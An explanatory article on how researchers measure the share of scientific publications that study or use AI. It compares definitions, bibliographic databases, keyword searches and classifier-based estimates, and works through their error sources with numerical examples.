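# The share of scientific publications that study or use artificial intelligence

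## What the share measures and where the counts come from

The AI share of scientific publications is the number of AI publications divided by the number of all publications in the same set and year. If a catalogue lists 2,000 papers for one year and 100 of them are AI papers, the AI share for that year is 5%. Published estimates range from under 1% to about 9%, partly because researchers define an AI paper differently and partly because they divide by different totals. For one estimate, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, searched publication records for AI phrases. Other groups have sorted papers by subject or looked for AI methods in abstracts.

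### Four meanings of an AI paper

AI has no agreed definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compiles statistics, cautions on its *Live data* page that problems of definition can still affect the results. For *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) asked four colleagues from sociology, archaeology, law and media studies to sort candidate AI terms and add their own. All four classed only 60 of the 115 terms on the final list as AI-related.

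Counts of AI papers measure one of four things. AI research develops or studies AI itself. AI adoption is the use of AI to collect or analyse a study's data. AI engagement is any mention of AI terms in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, whether or not the study used AI. AI-assisted writing is the use of a language model to draft or edit a paper on any subject.

Four invented papers show how far apart these can be.

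| Invented paper | AI research | AI adoption | AI engagement | AI-assisted writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm for training neural networks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A study that uses a neural network to find tumours in scans | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A law article on liability for AI errors | No | No | Yes | No |
| A field study of nesting birds, with English edited by a chatbot | No | No | No | Yes |

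In this small set of papers, the AI share is 25% for research, 25% for adoption, 75% for engagement and 25% for AI-assisted writing. Counting every paper that fits any of the four meanings gives a share of 100%.

Some of these entries are debatable. The training algorithm paper presumably also applies the algorithm to data, and Castro-Torres and colleagues concede that development and adoption are hard to separate in engineering and the physical sciences, where building an AI application is often the research question. The law article studies AI in a loose sense, so a scheme that sorts papers by subject might file it under AI research. The tumour study would drop out of the engagement count if its abstract mentioned only "automated image analysis". The bird study's record contains no AI terms, so a search for them will not find it.

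The law article matters most for trends. A search for AI terms counts it alongside the algorithm and the tumour study, so more commentary on AI, much of it critical, raises the engagement share even if no scientist changes method. Castro-Torres and colleagues therefore argue that growth in AI terms cannot show whether discussion, adoption or development is growing. They also object to the usual denominator, because it includes many theoretical or conceptual works that have no data to analyse and whose authors could hardly adopt AI in this sense. Restricting the count to a few data-heavy fields avoids this problem, but the share then no longer describes science as a whole.

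### The four databases

Nobody has a complete list of the world's papers, so researchers use bibliographic databases, which record each publication's title, authors, year and venue, and often its abstract. Four of these databases supply most of the counts.

The Dutch publisher Elsevier runs Scopus. A journal must have peer review, a serial number, and titles and abstracts in English to qualify, according to Elsevier's *Content policy and selection*. An advisory board with 17 subject chairs then reviews the candidates. Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide* (2023) reports that people suggest about 3,500 titles each year and Scopus accepts about 857 of them. Scopus also includes books and full conference papers, but not book reviews or conference abstracts. It held 90.6 million records in March 2023. It now holds more than 100 million, according to Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* (2026).

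Clarivate, an information company, runs Web of Science. In-house editors choose the journals for its main part, the Core Collection, and Clarivate says that under 15% pass. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* page lists over 22,000 journals and 101 million records for journal, conference and book content. Clarivate also sells a wider Web of Science platform with more than 271 million records, so the denominator is unclear when a source says only that it used "Web of Science". Research Commons, an addition to that platform, brought in 32 million records from open sources, according to Boğaziçi University Library's *Research Commons (RC)* page. It is outside the Core Collection, and Rutgers University Libraries' *Research Commons* page warns that its journals have not gone through the same evaluation.

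The Lens is a much broader catalogue from Cambia, a non-profit. It gathers records from sources such as PubMed, the index of medical literature, and Crossref, where publishers register identifiers for their papers. UW-Madison Libraries' *The Lens Data* page reports a total of 279,978,984 scholarly records. The Lens also holds about 159 million patent records, which do not belong in a count of papers.

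OpenAlex is the largest of the four. A non-profit now also called OpenAlex, formerly OurResearch, launched it in 2022 as a successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft had discontinued. The database includes articles, books, datasets and dissertations from any field and in any language. OpenAlex has no editorial board to screen records. It matches each incoming record to an existing work or decides whether to create a new one. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* page lists more than 320 million works in the curated core. About 190 million more, mostly datasets and repository records with sparse descriptions, are in an "expansion" that searches leave out unless the user asks to include it.

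The databases differ just as much in their totals for the years under study, which matter more than their totals since the first printed journals. For 2015 to 2022, Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, counted 22.6 million records in the Web of Science indexes they used, 27.6 million in Scopus and 76.8 million in OpenAlex. If each database held the same one million AI papers, the AI share would be 4.4% in Web of Science, 3.6% in Scopus and 1.3% in OpenAlex. The real gap should be smaller, since a bigger database also contains more AI papers, but how much smaller depends on what the extra records are. Culbert and colleagues found that these records have short reference lists and that papers in the selective databases seldom cite them. They recommended reducing OpenAlex to a core set of records before comparing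 it with the other two.

The types of document a database includes can raise or lower the AI share. AI researchers post many preprints (versions of papers released before peer review), so a count without them probably understates the share. OpenAlex includes preprints. Elsevier shows over two million in Scopus but leaves them out of Scopus Custom Data, the version it licenses for analysis. When preprints are included, a paper counts twice if the database fails to link the preprint to the journal version. Including full conference papers also raises the share, because computer scientists publish many papers at conferences. Including books probably lowers it, because they mostly add publications in the social sciences and humanities.

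An AI paper written in Portuguese or Indonesian counts toward the OpenAlex total, but a search for English AI phrases may leave it out of the AI count. Castro-Torres and colleagues therefore used software to translate their terms. According to the databases' own metadata, about 75% of OpenAlex is in English, compared with about 95% of Web of Science.

Missing abstracts can also lower the measured share, because a paper without one stays in the total but a search can catch it only by its title or keywords. Based on figures in the *Content Coverage Guide*, about 76% of Scopus records had an abstract in 2023, though many older documents never had one. Among 16.8 million recent papers that all three databases share, Culbert and colleagues found abstracts for 87% of the articles in OpenAlex and over 92% in each of the other two.

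Even when an abstract field contains text, that text may not be an abstract. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, examined 10,000 English-language journal records and found that 12% contained something else, such as a cookie banner or a citation, or only a fragment, such as a lone concluding sentence. The rate was 20.5% for papers from before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 to 2025. A search of abstracts will therefore tend to miss a larger share of old AI papers than of new ones, which makes the rise in AI's share of publications look steeper than it was.

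One remedy is to drop records without a usable abstract from both the numerator and the denominator. Castro-Torres and colleagues kept five types of work from 1960 to 2024 and required an abstract of at least 200 characters, which reduced the OpenAlex dataset from about 266 million works to just under 228 million. The resulting share applies only to papers with abstracts.

### How the share grows

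The number of AI papers can rise without any rise in the AI share, because the number of all papers rises too. Since the share is one count divided by another, its growth follows from theirs:

(1 + growth of share) = (1 + growth of AI papers) / (1 + growth of all papers)

Take the catalogue from the start, with 100 AI papers among 2,000. The next year AI papers increase by 26%, to 126, and all papers by 5%, to 2,100. The formula gives 1.26 / 1.05 = 1.20, so the share grows by 20%. The counts agree: 126 out of 2,100 is 6%, up from 5%. (Subtracting 5 from 26 gives 21, which is close, but the error widens as the growth rates get larger.)

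That change from 5% to 6% is an increase of one percentage point, the difference between the two shares, or of 20%, which is that difference divided by the starting share. A move from 0.5% to 0.6% is also an increase of 20%, but it adds only a tenth of a percentage point. A field with a small AI share can therefore have a high growth rate while AI remains rare in it.

### The 2024 break in OpenAlex

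The growth formula assumes that the catalogue works the same way in both years, but OpenAlex worked differently in 2024. The OECD uses OpenAlex's subject tags to identify AI papers, and its *OpenAlex Methodological note* reports a drop in the 2024 data. The note lists inaccurate metadata, changes in sources and data formats, inconsistent document types, difficulty telling authors apart, and outside factors that affected availability. The OECD regards these as mostly one-time shifts or temporary gaps and does not give the size of the drop.

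Other changes happened in the same period. At the end of 2023, OpenAlex (2023) warned users that a new system of topic labels would arrive early the next year with "some breaking changes". OpenAlex no longer maintains the older labels, called Concepts. The OECD's rule appears to depend on Concepts, because the OECD describes a set of 65,000 tags and there are only about 4,500 of the newer Topics. In November 2024, the abstracts of Elsevier's subscription articles disappeared from OpenAlex. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) puts the loss at up to 11.5 million abstracts across all years and traces a similar removal for Springer Nature to 2022.

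Missing records and tags distort raw counts most obviously. A chart of AI papers per year can turn down in 2024 even though research has not slowed. A share is more reliable, but only if the gaps affect AI papers and other papers in the same proportion. In the invented catalogue, the true share rises from 5% to 6%, which is growth of 20%. If 210 of the second year's 2,100 records are missing in that even way, the measured share is still 6%. If all 210 are non-AI papers, the share is 126 out of 1,890, or 6.7%, and the measured growth is 33%. If no records are missing but 21 AI papers lack their tags, the share is 105 out of 2,100, or 5%, and the measured growth is zero.

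The share also depends on when the data were downloaded. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared a copy of OpenAlex from September 2025 with one from February 2026, after OpenAlex had rebuilt the database. The September copy already had more journal articles for 2024 (5.75 million) than for 2023 (5.39 million), so by then journal articles, at least, showed no drop. The rebuild added another 3.2% to the 2024 figure and left 2018 almost unchanged. Repository records for 2018 to 2024 rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, mostly through the expansion, and the journals' portion of all records fell from 61% to 35%. If the number of AI papers had stayed the same, the AI share of all records would have fallen by more than two-fifths between the two copies, while the AI share of journal articles would hardly have changed.

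### Precision and recall

Even with a fixed definition and a sound catalogue, any method of labelling millions of papers makes mistakes. Researchers check a method by having people label a sample of the papers and comparing their labels with the method's. This gives estimates of precision, the fraction of papers labelled AI that are AI papers, and recall, the fraction of AI papers that the method finds.

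Suppose that a sample of 1,000 papers contains 50 real AI papers, and a method labels 60 papers as AI, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%. Its recall is 45/50, or 90%. The method reports an AI share of 6% when the truth is 5%, and the three numbers are connected:

measured share = true share × recall / precision

Here the true share is 5% × 0.90 / 0.75 = 6%. When precision and recall are equal, the errors cancel and the measured share is correct, even if the method mislabels individual papers.

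Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for precision and recall when the thing sought is rare. A method that labelled nothing as AI would classify 95% of the papers in this sample correctly. Kim and colleagues compared a language model's classifications of 1,000 abstracts as faulty or good with a human consensus, and the two agreed 96% of the time. The model correctly flagged 118 faulty abstracts, wrongly flagged 30 good ones and missed 10 faulty ones. Its recall was therefore 92%, but its precision was only 80%, and it put the rate of faulty abstracts at 14.8%, compared with 12.8% by human consensus.

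False alarms also distort growth, even when the method stays the same. The invented method above wrongly labels 15 of 950 non-AI papers. In an earlier year when only 10 of 1,000 papers were about AI, it would find 9 of them and add about 16 false alarms, for a measured share of 2.5% instead of 1%. Between the two years, the true share rose fivefold, from 1% to 5%, but the measured share rose only 2.4-fold, from 2.5% to 6%.

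## Estimates from AI terms in titles and abstracts

Term matching counts a paper as an AI paper if its title, abstract or keywords contain a phrase from a fixed list. A computer can search millions of records this way, and anyone with the list can repeat the search. But a match shows only that the phrase appears, so the method measures AI engagement. Published estimates range from just over 2.2% in 2018 to nearly 9% in 2022. Growth in AI papers can explain only part of that gap. They were increasing by 23% a year at the time of the 2018 count. At that rate, even with no increase in other papers, the share would have risen from 2.2% to about 5% by 2022. The rest of the gap comes from differences in lists, databases and denominators.

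### The OECD list and two Scopus figures

CSIRO and the OECD both use a list of phrases from the OECD's *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020), produced with Germany's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. The researchers extracted keywords from publications that Scopus classifies as AI, used text mining to add and refine terms, and had experts check the result. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), AI-related papers made up just over 2.2% of all publications in 2018. Their number grew by about 10% a year until 2015 and by 23% a year after that.

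The institute's summary does not give the number of phrases a paper had to contain to be counted. In a related OECD count of Scopus papers from 1996 to 2016, Galindo-Rueda required at least two, to reduce the risk of including unrelated papers. If the 2018 count used the same rule, accepting a single phrase should give a share above 2.2%. Galindo-Rueda found that AI papers increased by 150% between 2006 and 2016 while all papers increased by 50%, so the AI share grew by about two-thirds.

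For research grants, the OECD later adopted a compromise that classifies a project as AI if it has one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or at least two weaker ones. For publications, the OECD (2025) still refers readers to the 2020 search strategy in its bibliometric indicators.

A second Scopus figure is much higher. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes an AI share of 3.8% for 2019, up from 0.82% in 2000, and attributes it to Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. One year of growth at 23% would have raised the OECD's 2.2% to 2.7% at most, so the two counts must have identified AI papers differently. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not explain how AI papers were identified for the AI Index, and the 3.8% may not come from term matching at all. The same AI Index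 report also has a separate series for AI's share of journal publications in Microsoft Academic Graph, based on an OECD definition.

### CSIRO's count

Hajkowicz, Naughtin and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed count by field in *Artificial intelligence for science*, a CSIRO report. They searched The Lens for journal papers, books, book chapters and conference publications since 1960, and counted a publication as AI if it matched at least one of 214 phrases that the OECD had settled on in expert meetings in 2018 and 2019. The AI share was 1.2% in 2000, 3.1% in 2017 and 5.7% in 2022 up to 20 September. The 2023 journal version covers 137 million publications through 2021, of which 3.13 million matched. The share in 2021 was 5.3%.

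The table gives the AI share in six of the report's 26 broad fields, in percent.

| Field | 2000 | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 (to 20 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12.4 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 29.5 |
| Engineering | 3.0 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Neuroscience | 1.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Medicine | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Veterinary science | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

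Each paper is classified by the field of its journal or series, so a computer scientist's paper in a radiology journal counts as medicine. Veterinary science had the second-fastest growth of the six fields between 2015 and 2021, after arts and humanities, but still only about one in 90 of its papers was an AI paper. The 2022 drop in arts and humanities may be due to incomplete records for that year. CSIRO expected the shares to stay stable as the remaining records arrived, an assumption that seems safer for large fields than for small ones.

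### Checking the growth figures

The CSIRO report puts the number of AI publications at 159,426 in 2016 and 344,265 in 2022, or 2.2 times as many. But its 2022 data cover only 72% of the year. Scaled to a full year, the 2022 figure would be about 478,000, or about three times the 2016 figure.

The report's other totals suggest instead that 344,265 is the count for 2021, not 2022. The report found 3.35 million AI publications up to September 2022, while the journal version found 3.13 million up to the end of 2021, which leaves only about 220,000 for 2022. At the 2021 share of 5.3%, a count of 344,265 implies about 6.5 million publications in total, compared with 5.5 million in 2016. If 344,265 is the 2021 count, AI publications grew by about 17% a year between 2016 and 2021, all publications by 3% and the AI share by 13%.

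The journal version gives a faster growth rate, an average of 26% a year over the past five years, which is harder to believe than the 17%. Hajkowicz and colleagues also write there that over half of all AI publications date from those five years. In the CSIRO report, it takes the most recent seven years to reach half, with 1.6 million publications compared with 1.5 million in the 55 years before. Both statements cannot be true of the same data, because 2016 alone accounts for 159,426 publications. A rate of 26% would also require the total number of publications to have grown by nearly 12% a year, about three times the rate that Galindo-Rueda's figures imply for Scopus in the decade to 2016.

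The Lens can assign a publication to several fields, so counts by field can include the same publication more than once. The CSIRO report lists 461,000 AI publications in the physical sciences in 2021, which is more than the probable total for all of science. It also lists 55,374 in medicine, or 8.4% of all AI-related publications. At that percentage, the total would be about 659,000, which must be a count of field labels. Medicine's share of the 344,265 separate publications would be about 16%. The shares in the table do not have this problem, since each compares AI papers in a field with all papers in that field.

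### What "98% of fields" means

The journal version divides research into 333 narrow fields and reports that over 98% of them have at least one AI-related publication. The share was 14% in 1960, over half in 1972 and over 80% in 1986. It can hardly rise further, and a field with one matching paper counts as much as a field with thousands.

It is also very sensitive to false alarms. If a field publishes 2,000 papers a year and the search wrongly flags one in a thousand, the field will appear to have about two AI papers even if nobody in it works with AI. The 98% therefore shows that AI phrases turn up in almost every field, but not that AI is common in those fields or that researchers in all of them use it.

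Hajkowicz and colleagues also measured how evenly AI papers are spread, using the Gini coefficient. A value of 0 means that every field has the same number of AI papers, and 1 means that a single field has them all. The coefficient fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980 and has stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 since. So for four decades AI papers have remained about as concentrated as before, largely because computer science increased its own output faster than other fields. (Some concentration is unavoidable on this measure. Large fields would have more AI papers than small ones even if the AI share were identical everywhere.)

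### Testing the list

OECD researchers drew their first keywords from publications already classified as AI. A phrase that reliably indicates AI in a computer science journal can be misleading in other journals, and many of the 214 phrases listed in the CSIRO report have this problem.

"Ant colony" and "bee colony" are on the list because computer scientists have named search algorithms after them, but searching for these terms will also find entomology papers about ants and bees. "Pattern recognition" matches work on pattern recognition receptors, the proteins that immune cells use to detect microbes. "Cluster analysis" is a general statistical method for grouping similar cases, and "image processing" covers routine work on microscope pictures. A health economist may draw a "decision tree" to compare the costs of two treatments. The list also includes the single word "robot", which matches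 papers on robot-assisted surgery. "Neural network", the phrase that finds the most papers in several searches, can refer to actual neurons. This may contribute to the high AI share in neuroscience.

The list omits "expert system", although expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were a major branch of AI in the 1980s. This omission probably makes the estimated AI share too low in the early years and its later rise too steep. The list also omits "large language model", "foundation model" and "generative AI". Those omissions had little effect on the original count, which ended in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, but they matter for anyone who uses the list now. Many papers on language models will still match through "artificial intelligence" or "natural language processing", but others will be missed.

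Experts' lists of AI terms differ considerably. Hajkowicz and colleagues compared the OECD's 214 phrases with a list that Liu, Shapira and Yue published in 2021. They found an exact match for 25 phrases, a possible match for 76 and no match for 113.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) describes a Scopus search for 203 AI terms, which remained after generic ones were removed from a list of 364. The search found 5.19 million AI publications since 2000. Two of the remaining terms are doubtful. "Image processing" matched 579,306 of the publications, or 11%, and "pattern recognition" matched 262,294, or 5%. Dropping both would reduce the total by at most 16%, and by less in practice, because many of those papers also contain other AI terms.

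A few phrases account for most of the papers found this way. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) searched OpenAlex and found "neural network" in 45% of the flagged papers and "machine learning" in 22%. Rare phrases add fewer papers, and a hand check in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) suggests they can be less reliable. That study identified AI papers by a combination of subject labels and phrases. Of 100 flagged papers the researchers read, 17 were false positives that mentioned less common AI phrases. The method also missed 12 papers in a separate sample of 100 that the preprint server arXiv files under AI subjects.

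That is a precision of 83% and a recall of about 87%, so false positives and missed papers nearly cancel out, and the measured share would be about 5% too high in relative terms (for example, 5.25% instead of 5%). But the second sample came from categories such as machine learning and neural computing, where authors are likely to use the standard vocabulary. The method might miss more papers in chemistry or history. These rates also don't apply to the OECD's list, which has different phrases. The CSIRO report gives no precision or recall for its own search.

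*An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) found that a Web of Science search for "artificial intelligence" alone missed most AI-related articles. Even a perfect list of search terms would miss papers whose authors use AI without mentioning it. Hajkowicz and colleagues expect this to happen more often as AI becomes a normal research tool, which would make later counts too low.

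### Nearly 9% in 2022

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) give the highest of these estimates for science as a whole. They searched Semantic Scholar, an open index of academic papers, for every paper that engages with AI, including philosophical and ethical criticism of it. Nearly 9% of the 2022 papers in their dataset engaged with AI. They report growth of 1,293%, or about 14-fold, from 1985 to 2022. If that refers to the share of papers, the share was roughly 0.6% in 1985.

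The researchers started their list with a few obvious AI terms. They trained a program on AI papers from arXiv to find the ten words used in the most similar contexts to each term. AI experts at three American institutions then removed misleading candidates and added missing ones, and the team repeated both steps twice. The experts rejected "convolutional", which is also used in pure mathematics, and "ML", which can mean millilitre. A paper was counted if its abstract contained at least one term from the final list.

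The gap between CSIRO's 5.7% and this 9% probably has more to do with the denominator than with loose matching, since CSIRO also accepted a single match and its list includes phrases as broad as "robot". Duede and colleagues kept only papers with an English abstract, and they left out law, sociology and geography because the index covered those fields unevenly. Their final dataset had 77.4 million papers, while the full index had 213.6 million records, of which only 47% had an abstract. CSIRO kept papers without abstracts in its total. If Duede and colleagues had done the same, the AI share would have been a little over 4%, assuming that the 47% figure also held for 2022 and that the papers without abstracts added no matches.

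The figure of nearly 9% therefore covers only English-language papers with abstracts in 20 fields. It may be a better guide to how often researchers mention AI than a figure that counts every paper with a missing abstract as a non-AI paper. But multiplying it by the world's total output would not give a reliable number of AI papers.

### The natural sciences in 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 80,150 AI-related natural science articles in Web of Science for 2025, up 26% from 63,547 in 2024.

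| Group | AI articles in 2025 | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 20,460 | 8.8% |
| Life sciences | 28,910 | 6.5% |
| Physical sciences | 33,050 | 5.8% |
| Natural sciences overall | 80,150 | 6.8% |

In 2010, all four shares were below 1%. The overall count is slightly smaller than the sum of the three groups because it includes an article only once when it belongs to more than one group.

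According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI searched the Core Collection on 20 March 2026 with seven terms. Four are long-established ("artificial intelligence", "neural network", "machine learning" and "deep learning"), and three refer to newer systems ("generative AI", "large language model" and "foundation model"). Stanford HAI combined the terms with Web of Science subject categories and kept only documents classed as articles. The short list avoids papers about ants, bees and immune receptors, although "neural network" can still pick up neuroscience papers. It also misses papers that name only a specific technique, such as "random forest" or "support vector machine".

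The report's highlights describe the range of 5.8% to 8.8% as AI's share of "scientific research output depending on the field". That description is too broad, because the search did not cover several major areas as fields. It left out computer science, where CSIRO had found the highest shares, and engineering, where it had found some of the next-highest. It also left out the social sciences and humanities, where shares were mostly low. The appendix lists medicine as a discipline, but the AI Index probably included only part of it. The life-science figures imply a total of only about 446,000 articles, while CSIRO's figures imply about two million medical publications in The Lens in 2021.

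The 26% increase is in the number of AI articles, so the AI share grew more slowly if the natural sciences published more articles overall. Some 2025 articles had probably not reached the database by March 2026, which would make the increase look too small. The search terms make it look too large, because "large language model" and "generative AI" also match articles that only discuss chatbots or test their answers.

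## Estimates from classifying each paper's subject or methods

Other researchers have used software to label each paper by its subject or by the methods that produced its results, in order to separate papers that study or use AI from those that only mention it. In fields covered by both approaches, shares based on methods are mostly lower than those from term matching.

### Subject labels

OpenAlex attaches subject labels to papers automatically. OECD.AI, the OECD's online observatory for AI policy, counts a paper as AI if one of its labels falls under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers labelled "computer vision", "speech recognition" or "natural language processing" count only if they also belong to one of those two fields. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* describes the results as "likely to be conservative" for this reason.

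A paper can have several labels, so the OECD would count a radiology study that uses a neural network to find tumours if it were also labelled as machine learning. The count therefore mixes research on AI with some research that only uses it, in proportions that depend on the labelling software. The 2024 break in OpenAlex also affects the count.

Stanford HAI used the CSO Classifier for its own count. The program assigns papers to about 15,000 computer science topics by looking for topic names in the title and abstract, then inferring related topics from the way words are used. It then drops topics that don't fit with the others and adds the broader areas that the rest belong to. A paper on prompt engineering can therefore count as AI even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

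The classifier found about 258,000 English-language AI publications within computer science in 2024, or 40.9% of that field's publications in OpenAlex. The number of AI publications grew 6.3% from 2023, compared with an average of nearly 9% a year since 2013. Some of the slowdown may come from the data, since the proportion of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI thinks is probably due to changes in metadata coverage.

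The 40.9% is a share of computer science publications, not of all science, so a chemistry paper that uses a neural network is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The underlying figures imply a total of only about 631,000 computer science publications.

The AI share depends heavily on the denominator. About 124,000 of the AI publications appeared in journals, roughly 2.2% of the 5.75 million journal articles Haupka found in OpenAlex for 2024. The AI share of all journal articles must be higher, since the 124,000 leaves out AI papers in every other field.

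### AI use in six natural sciences

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched for papers that use AI in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods appears.

They trained BERT, a language model, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. The first AI examples came from eight AI journals and conferences, and the non-AI examples were a random 1% of the other papers in the six sciences. They then ran the model on all of OpenAlex, found more venues whose papers looked like AI papers, and used those venues to train it again. The final version classified 310,957 of 41.3 million papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

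The choice of training examples may make this figure too low. The AI examples came from AI venues, where papers usually centre on an AI method, so the model may miss a biology paper that uses one for a single step of its analysis. Some of the randomly chosen "non-AI" papers must also have used AI, which would have trained the model to reject similar ones. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach misses subtle and unmentioned uses of AI.

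Their idea of AI is also broad in that it includes principal component analysis, a technique for condensing many variables into a few. It is one of the most common methods in the flagged papers, but Castro-Torres and colleagues list it among ordinary statistical methods.

To check the model, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts to each paper. They almost always agreed with each other. Compared with their majority verdicts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

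F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.852 for papers published before 2015, 0.896 for those from 2015 to 2022 and 0.892 for later ones. Such small changes could hardly have produced the rise in AI papers. But an F1 score does not indicate whether the measured AI share is too high or too low. With a precision of 95% and a recall of 81%, the score is about 0.87 and the measured share is 15% too low. Swapping the two percentages gives the same score, but a share that is 17% too high.

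*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared the model's classifications with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini agreed on 80% of the papers the model classed as AI-related and classed the other 20% as non-AI.

The 0.75% figure understates the current share because it covers 45 years, during which the AI share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology. Only 4.8 million of the papers, or 12%, date from 2023 or later. If the AI share before 2023 averaged 0.6%, about 219,000 of the AI papers would date from those years. The remaining 92,000 would make up 1.9% of the papers published since the start of 2023.

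The paper's chart supports a figure of about that size, since the scale of its panel for December 2020 to March 2025 runs from 0 to 2%. Stanford HAI's term search put the AI share of natural science articles at 6.8% in 2025, more than three times as high. The two counts use different databases and cover medicine differently, so the gap may not be due entirely to the classifier.

### Methods extracted from abstracts

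Castro-Torres and colleagues cover all of science, using just under 228 million works from OpenAlex. They ran a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on each abstract. The model first copied out the sentences describing the study's methods. It then used only those sentences to list the methods and label whether any were related to AI.

The first step is meant to remove passing mentions of AI. If an abstract says that machine learning has transformed medicine and then describes a survey of nurses, only the sentence about the survey should reach the second step. The instructions did not define AI, so the model relied on what it had learned about the term. The researchers also tried instructions that included examples of AI and non-AI methods.

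Among works that report a method, AI adoption in 2024 ranged from 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities to 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering. Only about half of all works in each domain reported a method, so the last column of the table shows half of each percentage.

| Domain | AI share of works that report a method, 2024 | Approximate AI share of all works with a usable abstract, 2024 |
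|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Castro-Torres and colleagues' figures show that roughly one in nineteen published works in the physical sciences and engineering relied on AI. Among works that report a method, the share was more than one in ten, though they state this higher share as if it applied to all published works in these fields.

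Their denominator leaves out theoretical works, as they intended, but also empirical studies whose abstracts don't describe a method. In 1960, only about 5% of works in the social sciences and humanities reported a method. As that proportion rose, the AI share of all works grew faster than the AI share of works with a reported method.

Individual fields differ more than the four domains do. Among works that report a method, the AI share in 2024 was 23.5% in computer science, 10% in neuroscience, 5.7% in business and management, and 5.4% in cardiology. It was below 1% in education, ecology, and the arts and humanities. The computer science figure is well under Stanford HAI's 40.9% for the same field, year and database, even though its denominator is narrower. Many computer science papers are about AI but don't apply it to a research question, which probably explains part of the difference.

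Between 2005 and 2024, AI adoption rose at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, an early adopter, where it nearly tripled. In medicine it rose about 20-fold, or 17% a year.

### Adoption compared with engagement

Castro-Torres and colleagues also measured AI engagement by searching the same works for 60 AI terms. They treat the difference between engagement and adoption as a rough measure of how many works discuss AI without using it.

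Engagement has long been higher than adoption in the physical sciences and engineering, where researchers name the AI methods they develop, and in the social sciences and humanities, where they comment on AI. Engagement and adoption were about equal in the life sciences until 2002 and in the health sciences until 2014. Engagement has since been higher in both, which may mean that discussion of AI has begun to grow there too.

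Some of the difference could come from false matches. The 60 terms include "fine tuning", which physicists use about the constants of nature, and "training model", which can mean a way of training teachers or athletes. The difference would also include papers that use AI and contain one of the terms, but describe their use of AI too vaguely for the language model to recognise.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) more directly separate papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it. They search OpenAlex for AI keywords and filter out false matches with language models. They discard papers that only discuss AI and classify the others by whether they develop new AI methods, adapt AI to a problem in another field, or apply an existing model as a tool.

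This method would keep the tumour study and drop a law article on liability for AI errors. It would still miss papers that do not match the keywords, because they never reach the sorting step. Ding and colleagues' dataset also cannot be used to calculate an AI share, because it includes only a 2% sample of the non-AI papers.

Far more papers discuss the newest AI systems than use them. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) examined half a million papers for signs of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A language model read the passages where papers cited a foundation model and judged whether the authors had used it. Only 1% of publications used one, and most papers that discussed foundation models did not use them. In linguistics, though, more than a third of papers used them.

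### Abstracts compared with full texts

An abstract has room for only the main methods, so Castro-Torres and colleagues repeated their analysis on the methods sections of 347,522 articles from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers most of science. They found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the same articles' abstracts.

| Domain of the *PLOS ONE* articles | AI share from abstracts | AI share from full texts |
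|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The researchers conclude that their main figures are too low, but doubt that AI adoption across science is as high as the full texts suggest. *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly empirical, quantitative work. The model found a method in about 97% of the journal's abstracts, compared with about half of all abstracts in OpenAlex in 2024. A full methods section also gives the model more chances to mistake something for AI, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

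They also say that the two approaches agree on the trend. Both show growth, but the AI share grew much faster in abstracts than in full texts. Between the period up to 2019 and the years 2020 to 2024, it rose 4.2-fold in abstracts (from 1.1% to 4.6%) and 2.2-fold in full texts (from 5.6% to 12.4%).

Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that scientists now report AI methods in abstracts more consistently than they used to. If so, part of the growth in every estimate based on abstracts comes from this change in reporting, and the use of AI grew more slowly than those estimates indicate.

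### How many AI papers the model misses

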